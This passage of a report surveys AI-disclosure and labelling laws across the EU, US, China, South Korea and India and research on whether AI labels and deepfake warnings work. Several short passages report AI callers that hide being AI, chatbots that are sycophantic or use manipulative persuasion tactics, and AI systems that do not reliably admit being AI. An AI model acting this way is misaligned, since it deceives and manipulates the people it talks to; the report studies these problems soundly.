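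A podcast app could show an icon, while a radio programme would need spoken words. Under the guidelines, a label at the beginning isn't enough if people are likely to tune in later. News organisations have less to change for text. Media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the human-review exemption, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

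### When is a machine "obvious"?

A provider can skip the notice under paragraph 1 if someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission reads this exception strictly. An average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt, and knowing that chatbots exist doesn't count as recognising one. The provider can't rely on the exception if children, older people or people with disabilities may use the system and would find it less obvious that it is a machine.

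Based on the detection results so far, hardly any human-sounding system open to the public would meet that test. With a suitable persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human in writing more often than real people were. Conversational speech systems were much easier to recognise, but the best of them was still judged human in 31% of English dialogues.

The participants in those experiments knew that a machine might be present. Disclosure laws concern people who may have had no warning, so the experiments probably overstate how easily such people would detect a machine. Figueiredo and colleagues' simulated phone calls are closer to the situation the law covers. Even in those calls, 18% of participants did not report afterwards that they had soon recognised the AI caller.

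The guidelines list a robotic voice among the factors that can make a machine more obvious. This factor deserves little weight, because real people can sound robotic too. The setting is a better guide, and most of the Commission's examples of obvious machines depend on it: a coding assistant for professional developers, an assistant for trained staff, and a character in a single-player video game.

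Some American laws instead require a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. The difference matters for systems that most people, but not all, recognise as machines. If 18 callers in 100 don't notice that they are talking to a machine, a European provider can hardly claim that callers are left in almost no doubt, but a company under the American wording could argue that a reasonable person would notice, as the other 82 did.

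### The United States

In February 2024, weeks after the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore need prior consent for most calls that use one, and the message must identify who is responsible for it. Callers don't have to say that the voice is synthetic. The Act already restricted calls that use recordings of human voices, so the ruling mainly closed a possible loophole for AI.

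Despite the FCC's ruling, a judge could decide that an AI voice is not "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act. The FCC's fine over the Biden robocall was for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been just as illegal with a human voice.

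In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to announce an AI-generated voice at the start of the call. It had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

California has gone further, through separate laws for different media.

| California law | In force since | What it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot disclosure law (SB 1001) | July 2019 | Automated online accounts | Do not hide a bot in order to deceive people into a purchase or a vote |
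| Robocall law (AB 2905) | January 2025 | Recorded phone messages | Tell the recipient if the message uses an AI-generated voice |
| Companion chatbot law (SB 243) | January 2026 | Chatbots that meet social needs | Give notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot human |
| AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | August 2026 | Images, sound and video | Embed a hidden mark, offer users a visible or audible label, and provide a free detector |

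The bot law applies only online and only to people who intend to deceive. The companion law protects children more than adults, because operators must remind users that the chatbot isn't human at least every three hours if they know those users are minors. The AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 also takes effect. The amendment also gave large online platforms separate duties starting in January 2027.

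Other states have focused on chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users at the start of an interaction, and every three hours while it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. Maine's law, in force since September 2025, requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might think it was human. In Utah, most businesses have to disclose AI only when a customer clearly asks, although licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations. Waiting for customers to ask works poorly for the people who most need disclosure, because someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person has no reason to ask.

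New York also requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but the law exempts audio advertisements. This is one of the few cases where lawmakers have regulated voice less strictly than video. The experiments don't support the distinction, since neither Groh's nor Cooke's participants did better on sound alone than on video with sound.

### China, South Korea and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both labels that people can notice and information in the file's metadata. Text needs a written notice or symbol, video needs a label on the opening frame and around the player, and sound needs either a spoken statement or a rhythm. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Listeners who don't know the signal will hear only beeps, which supports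 the EU's view that a tone alone isn't enough in a conversation.

The Chinese measures also require users to declare synthetic material when they post it, and platforms to check the metadata. If a platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the item as suspected synthetic content. A provider may give an unlabelled copy to a user who asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a record for at least six months.

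South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires businesses to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and to label its output. An ordinary label can be machine-readable if the business also tells the user that AI generated the material. Labels on realistic synthetic sound, images or video must be clearly recognisable to users. These duties fall on companies that supply AI products and services, so someone who only uses such a product to make a video has no duty under the Act. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

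India's amendment to its rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. It covers sound, images and video that look or sound real and show a person or event. Visual material needs a prominent label, sound needs a spoken disclosure at the start, and both need permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. An October 2025 draft would have required labels to fill at least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of a recording's length, but the government dropped this requirement from the final rules.

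### Is there a good reason to treat text more lightly?

The table compares the rules for content. Laws on conversation work differently, and many of them deal mainly with written chat.

| Rules | Text | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, labels | Public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility | Deepfakes | Deepfakes |
| EU, marking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | Yes | Yes |
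| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes, but the label can be machine-readable | Clearly recognisable label if realistic | Clearly recognisable label if realistic |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |

Difficulty of detection can't justify the difference. Most readers do little better than guessing, so they need as much help as listeners do.

A better argument is that a recording serves as evidence in a way that a transcript does not. Most readers know that anyone can type a sentence and attribute it to a president, but a recording seems to show that the president said it. This is a reason to be stricter about impersonation by voice or video, even if people were equally bad at recognising all synthetic media. The argument doesn't apply to much of what the EU calls a deepfake, such as a generated picture of a product.

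The EU's exemption for reviewed text is based instead on accountability. The Commission wants the public to be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility, so that readers misled by an article know whom to blame. Fact-checking also addresses inaccuracy, the most important harm in news. But it doesn't tell readers whether a machine wrote the article, which is the label's purpose. Under the exemption, readers who want to know this for its own sake need not be told if an editor has properly reviewed the article.

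The exemption for text that an editor has reviewed does not extend to audio. Suppose a newspaper's editor checks an AI-written article and publishes it in print and as a podcast, read by a clone of the regular presenter's voice. The podcast needs a label but the printed version does not, even though the words and the editor are the same. This difference makes more sense if labels are meant to tell people who is speaking than if they are meant to warn people about unreliable content.

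The exclusion of private correspondence is harder to defend, since AI-written phishing has worked about as well as phishing written by human experts. Paragraph 1 may still apply if an AI agent sends the messages itself, and the Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. If a person reviews and sends each message, neither paragraph requires telling the recipient that AI was used. But a labelling rule for private email would mostly burden people who use AI to tidy their letters, since phishers would ignore it.

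### Who complies?

Disclosure rules won't protect people who answer scam calls, because fraudsters won't label their fakes. The AI Act excludes purely personal use, including deepfakes shared on social media without a professional purpose. However, the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so the Act, read literally, would require a habitual scammer to disclose a cloned voice. Breaking that rule could add a fine to the scammer's other penalties after an arrest.

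Lawful users often don't disclose either. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, reported 164 ads made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October its count had reached 220 (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

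Many campaigns don't have to disclose their use of AI, so the 70% figure shows roughly how often advertisers leave out a disclosure, not how often they break the law. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes the practice as largely unregulated, with some campaigns disclosing voluntarily. A bill to require disclosure passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

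The true share of AI-made ads without a disclosure is probably higher, because researchers can count only the ads they recognise as AI-made and may miss convincing ones that have no label.

When labelling is this patchy, a missing label is weak evidence that a video is genuine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 campaign videos are synthetic and 30 of those carry a label. Of the 970 unlabelled videos, 70 (about 7%) are synthetic, compared with 10% of all the videos. If 95 of the 100 carried a label, the share among unlabelled videos would fall to about 0.6%. Labelling can therefore make unlabelled videos more trustworthy, but only if nearly everyone who makes synthetic videos complies.

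A label can also be lost before the content reaches a viewer. Under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts other people's content isn't a deployer, and Article 50 doesn't require it to preserve labels and marks, though the Commission strongly encourages it to. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists prominent markings among the measures that the largest platforms may use to reduce risks, and these markings can cover fakes made without AI. China and India require platforms to check and label content, which gives regulators fewer parties to monitor than if they had to pursue every user.

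Machine-readable marking depends less on the honesty of the person making the fake, because the provider adds the mark before the user receives the file. A scammer who cloned a voice with a commercial service would have to remove the watermark or hope that nobody checked for it. Providers of open-source systems have the same duty under Article 50, but someone who runs the software on their own computer can often switch the marking off. Companies that supply only a component, such as a model that others build into a system, have no marking duty. A bank that checks calls for watermarks could catch careless criminals, but it couldn't assume that a call without a watermark was genuine.

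## Do labels help, and do warnings make people doubt genuine material?

Labels help people recognise a fake, but often don't stop it from influencing them. In three experiments with deepfake videos, about half the viewers who had read a warning about the specific video they were watching still used it to judge someone guilty. General warnings that fakes exist can also make people doubt genuine material.

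### Labels on written messages and chatbots

Telling people that an AI wrote something hardly changes how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

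*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found the same for conversations with a chatbot. People's support for a policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 if they had seen an EU-style AI label and by 12.6 points if they hadn't. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label (97.8%) recalled it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. Telling people that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them did make it less persuasive.

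Most people who use a chatbot already know that it is a machine, so a label saying so gives them little reason to change their minds. More informative warnings have larger effects, though sometimes still small ones. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a system that agreed with users too readily. A plain AI notice did not detectably change people's opinion of the system. Warnings about its flattery lowered their trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on whether they followed its advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics, with stronger results. People who used it changed their beliefs less and rated the chatbot as much less ethical.

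*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels can also make a text seem less accurate without changing much else. That response can be rational. A label should matter more for a video than for an argument, because a reader can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but a recording is evidence of what someone said only if it is genuine.

### Deepfake videos with a warning

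In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made videos of two fictional people confessing. In Experiments 1 and 2, a local official admitted taking a bribe, and in Experiment 3 a vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, but only in Experiment 2.

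The table gives the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fake | – | – | 53% |
| Experiment 2, fake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Experiment 2, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Experiment 3, fake | 88% | – | 56% |
| Experiment 3, real | 83% | – | 79% |

When noise from a slot machine covered the bribe confession, only 10% to 12% of viewers judged the official guilty because of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the fake's influence in Experiment 2. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the rest of the influence, though it may have contributed. In Experiment 1, 28 of the 52 viewers who said they thought the video was a deepfake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

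These figures probably overstate how stubborn people would be in real life. The official didn't exist, and viewers had no other evidence about him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the video as part of the story, as a film viewer might call a character a murderer. The study also counted "maybe yes" as a judgement of guilt.

The reasons people gave suggest that a warning changes what they see. Without a warning, viewers in Experiment 2 thought the fake and the real video were about equally likely to be deepfakes. After the specific warning, 28 of 34 viewers called the fake a deepfake. Of those 28, 20 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. The warning probably led most of them to look for faults, and some may have found faults that weren't there.

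*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who had read only the background. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

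The researchers suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story, because it discredits the deepfake without identifying anyone else as the driver of the car. The warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", so participants could reasonably remain a little suspicious of the politician. However, they saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds, so a small label in a busy feed would probably have less effect.

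Deepfakes may damage a person's reputation even when viewers doubt them. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations, although viewers found the videos far less believable than genuine material.

### What happens to items without a label

When some items carry a warning, people tend to trust the others more, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

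Labels on pictures can lead people to believe false claims and doubt true ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images. People were judging whether a claim was true by where its picture came from, which is unreliable because a liar can use a real photograph of a flood in another country, and a charity can put a generated picture next to a correct statistic.

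*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports earlier research in which AI labels lowered trust in headlines, even true ones, because participants assumed AI had written the whole article.

When labels are reliable, it is reasonable to be slightly more confident that a human made an unlabelled item, but not that the item is accurate. Labelling only some items also creates suspicion. In an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, and most online feeds now mix human and AI material.

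Much of this harm falls on honest users. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which *Unspectacular Feed* also describes, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who don't disclose their AI use avoid this loss of trust unless they are found out.

### Labelling a voice

A video can show a label for as long as it plays, but a phone call has to use a spoken notice, which lasts only a few seconds. A distracted listener may miss it.

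*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports the largest test of a spoken notice, in which a truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Announcing at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, drivers who heard the notice were more likely to hang up. Enough drivers must have noticed the announcement to change the result, but the experiment doesn't show how many missed it.

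The platform could also cancel out the effect of the notice by making the chatbot sound more human. Adding interjections and filler words such as "um" raised the response rate by over 5.6% and made conversations about 25% longer, and it still improved results when the chatbot gave the notice. Drivers also told the more human-sounding chatbot more about themselves. A company can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and still win people's trust by making its chatbot sound human.

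A label can affect listeners' ratings more than the voice itself does. Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *The label effect in speech perception*, had 200 people rate excerpts from novels, read by human speakers and ElevenLabs clones, some with false labels. Listeners preferred human voices overall, but they rated clones labelled "human" above human voices labelled "AI-generated". A wrong label could therefore harm a human narrator.

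The timing of a notice also matters. For *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) designed 20 privacy notices for apps on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and showed recordings of them to 160 users. Users generally preferred a spoken notice in Alexa's usual voice, just before the app asked for personal information. The study measured users' preferences but not which notices caught their attention. Still, an AI caller could repeat its notice before asking for a password or payment, when the information is most useful.

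Some AI callers do not say that they are AI. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who called about selling property, was an AI. She could have asked whether he was one, but *Disclosure By Design* (2026), which tested whether AI systems admit that they are AI, concludes that getting them to do so reliably remains a technical challenge.

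King describes WavMark, an inaudible watermark designed to survive compression, added noise and filtering. A phone that detected such a mark could display a warning throughout the call. But even a warning that everyone noticed might not prevent fraud. In a survey experiment with 4,100 Americans, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* found that the caller's persuasiveness best predicted whether people complied, regardless of whether they thought the caller was human or AI.

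### Books accused of being AI-written

People also call genuine material synthetic, and in book reviews they do so without a researcher asking about AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. A language model marked 38 (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book, although two of these made no such claim. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. Dibia chose the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful, so the share among all reviews would be lower.

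Nobody can check most of these accusations. Dibia didn't try to establish which books contained AI text, partly because detectors can miss the output of a model trained to imitate an author. Two accusations must be false, since they concern books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven reviewers gave no evidence. However, four books drew accusations from more than one reviewer, along with concrete evidence such as AI-generated images or an author who seemed not to exist.

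Reviews of older books give a rough estimate of how often readers wrongly accuse human authors of using AI. Dibia's figures imply that 223 of the reviews were about books published before 2023, and only two of those (0.9%) called the book AI-written, compared with 34 of 640 (5.3%) for newer books. If "AI-written" were just a new insult for a dull book, the two rates should be closer. But some reviews of older books predate ChatGPT, and readers who notice an old publication date have little reason to suspect AI. The false alarm rate for recent human-written books could therefore be well above 0.9%.

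A book's subject also affects how readers explain its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI or machine learning blamed AI, compared with 4% of those for gardening, history and self-help books. Guides to computer security exams also drew accusations of AI use, perhaps because they have to follow a published list of topics. Some reviewers cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas Russell's experienced readers associated AI with flawless grammar.

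The accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. Half of the critical reviews collected for *The ChatGPT Millionaire* alleged AI authorship, but the book averaged 4.1 stars and ranked second in its category. Dibia studied only bestsellers, however, so the sample would exclude any book that suspicion had kept off the list.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about recordings can hurt innocent people, but it can also help guilty people dismiss true evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". For instance, the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

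Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five experiments with 15,287 Americans to test the tactic of calling a true story false. Participants learned of a real, embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. In two of the experiments, some watched a video of the remark and others read it. The politician then supposedly either stayed silent or called the story false and misleading. The denial either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

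| Denial, compared with silence | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | Support rose by 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | Support rose by 0.15 and 0.21 standard deviations | No clear effect in 2021; a rise of 0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician after reading about the scandal fell from 44% to 32–34% when the politician called the story misinformation. This claim worked well against text but mostly failed against video, probably because a transcript doesn't show that the politician said the words. In a separate experiment with text, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a simple denial. Some of the benefit may therefore come from denying the story rather than from fear of fakes.

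Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, argue that video no longer gives such protection. They showed 182 German speakers genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

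This contradicts Schiff and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their video experiments compared the lie with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the accusation. Much of the gap could come from the damage done by admitting to being drunk at work. Believing that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The German participants were also unlikely to know the politicians, and slurred speech is easier to blame on software than a clear insult is. An experiment comparing silence, an apology and a deepfake claim, using recent videos, would help settle the matter. It should also include sound recordings, since both teams tested only text or video.

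Neither team found that falsely calling material fake lowered general trust in the media. But a single claim in an experiment may be too little to have that effect, and people who hear such claims for years could react differently.

### When is a warning worth the suspicion it causes?

A correct label on a particular fake helps viewers tell it from real material because it gives them information they couldn't get by looking. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, nearly equal shares of viewers relied on the fake and the real video when neither had a warning. When only the fake had a specific warning, 47% relied on the fake and 90% on the real video.

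This advantage depends on accurate labels. If 1% of videos were fake, a platform that wrongly labelled 1% of the genuine ones would label about as many genuine videos as fake ones. A false label made the real bribe video seem more likely to be a deepfake, but had no clear effect on how people judged the real video of the influencer.

Generic warnings don't identify which item is fake. In the bribe experiment, the generic warning didn't make viewers more likely to say the fake was a deepfake, but it lowered their belief in the official's guilt after both videos. Belief fell by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale for the fake and by 0.7 points for the real video, though the difference between these drops could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings altogether.

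An earlier experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, warned people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% chose the fake and nothing else, and nearly half chose more than one video. Those who chose at most one were right about 40% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Some people could evidently use the warning to find the fake, while many others just became suspicious.

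Whether extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. Groh and colleagues showed people an obvious deepfake first, which raised suspicion of fabricated speeches by 7.4 percentage points and of genuine ones by 6.3. If 1% of 10,000 clips were fake, the same increases would lead people to doubt about 7 more fakes and 624 more genuine clips. Showing the deepfake would then be worthwhile only if believing a fake did at least 84 times as much harm as doubting a genuine clip. If half the clips were fake, people would doubt 370 more fakes and 315 more genuine clips.

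Some loss of trust may be justified even without a warning. Dibia points out that if some kinds of book contain more AI text, readers are right to be more suspicious of them, and self-published books did attract more accusations. Spearing and colleagues also accept that scepticism can help people resist misinformation. Convincing recordings are easier to fake than they were ten years ago, so the same level of trust would now be too high. The lower accuracy on genuine speech in the 2026 listening game could therefore partly reflect a sensible adjustment.

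That argument supports doubt in proportion to how common fakes are, just as with phone calls. An anonymous clip in a feed full of generated video deserves much more doubt than footage from several broadcasters who were at the event. A politician's claim that footage is fake should add very little doubt, because a guilty politician has as much reason to make it as an innocent one.
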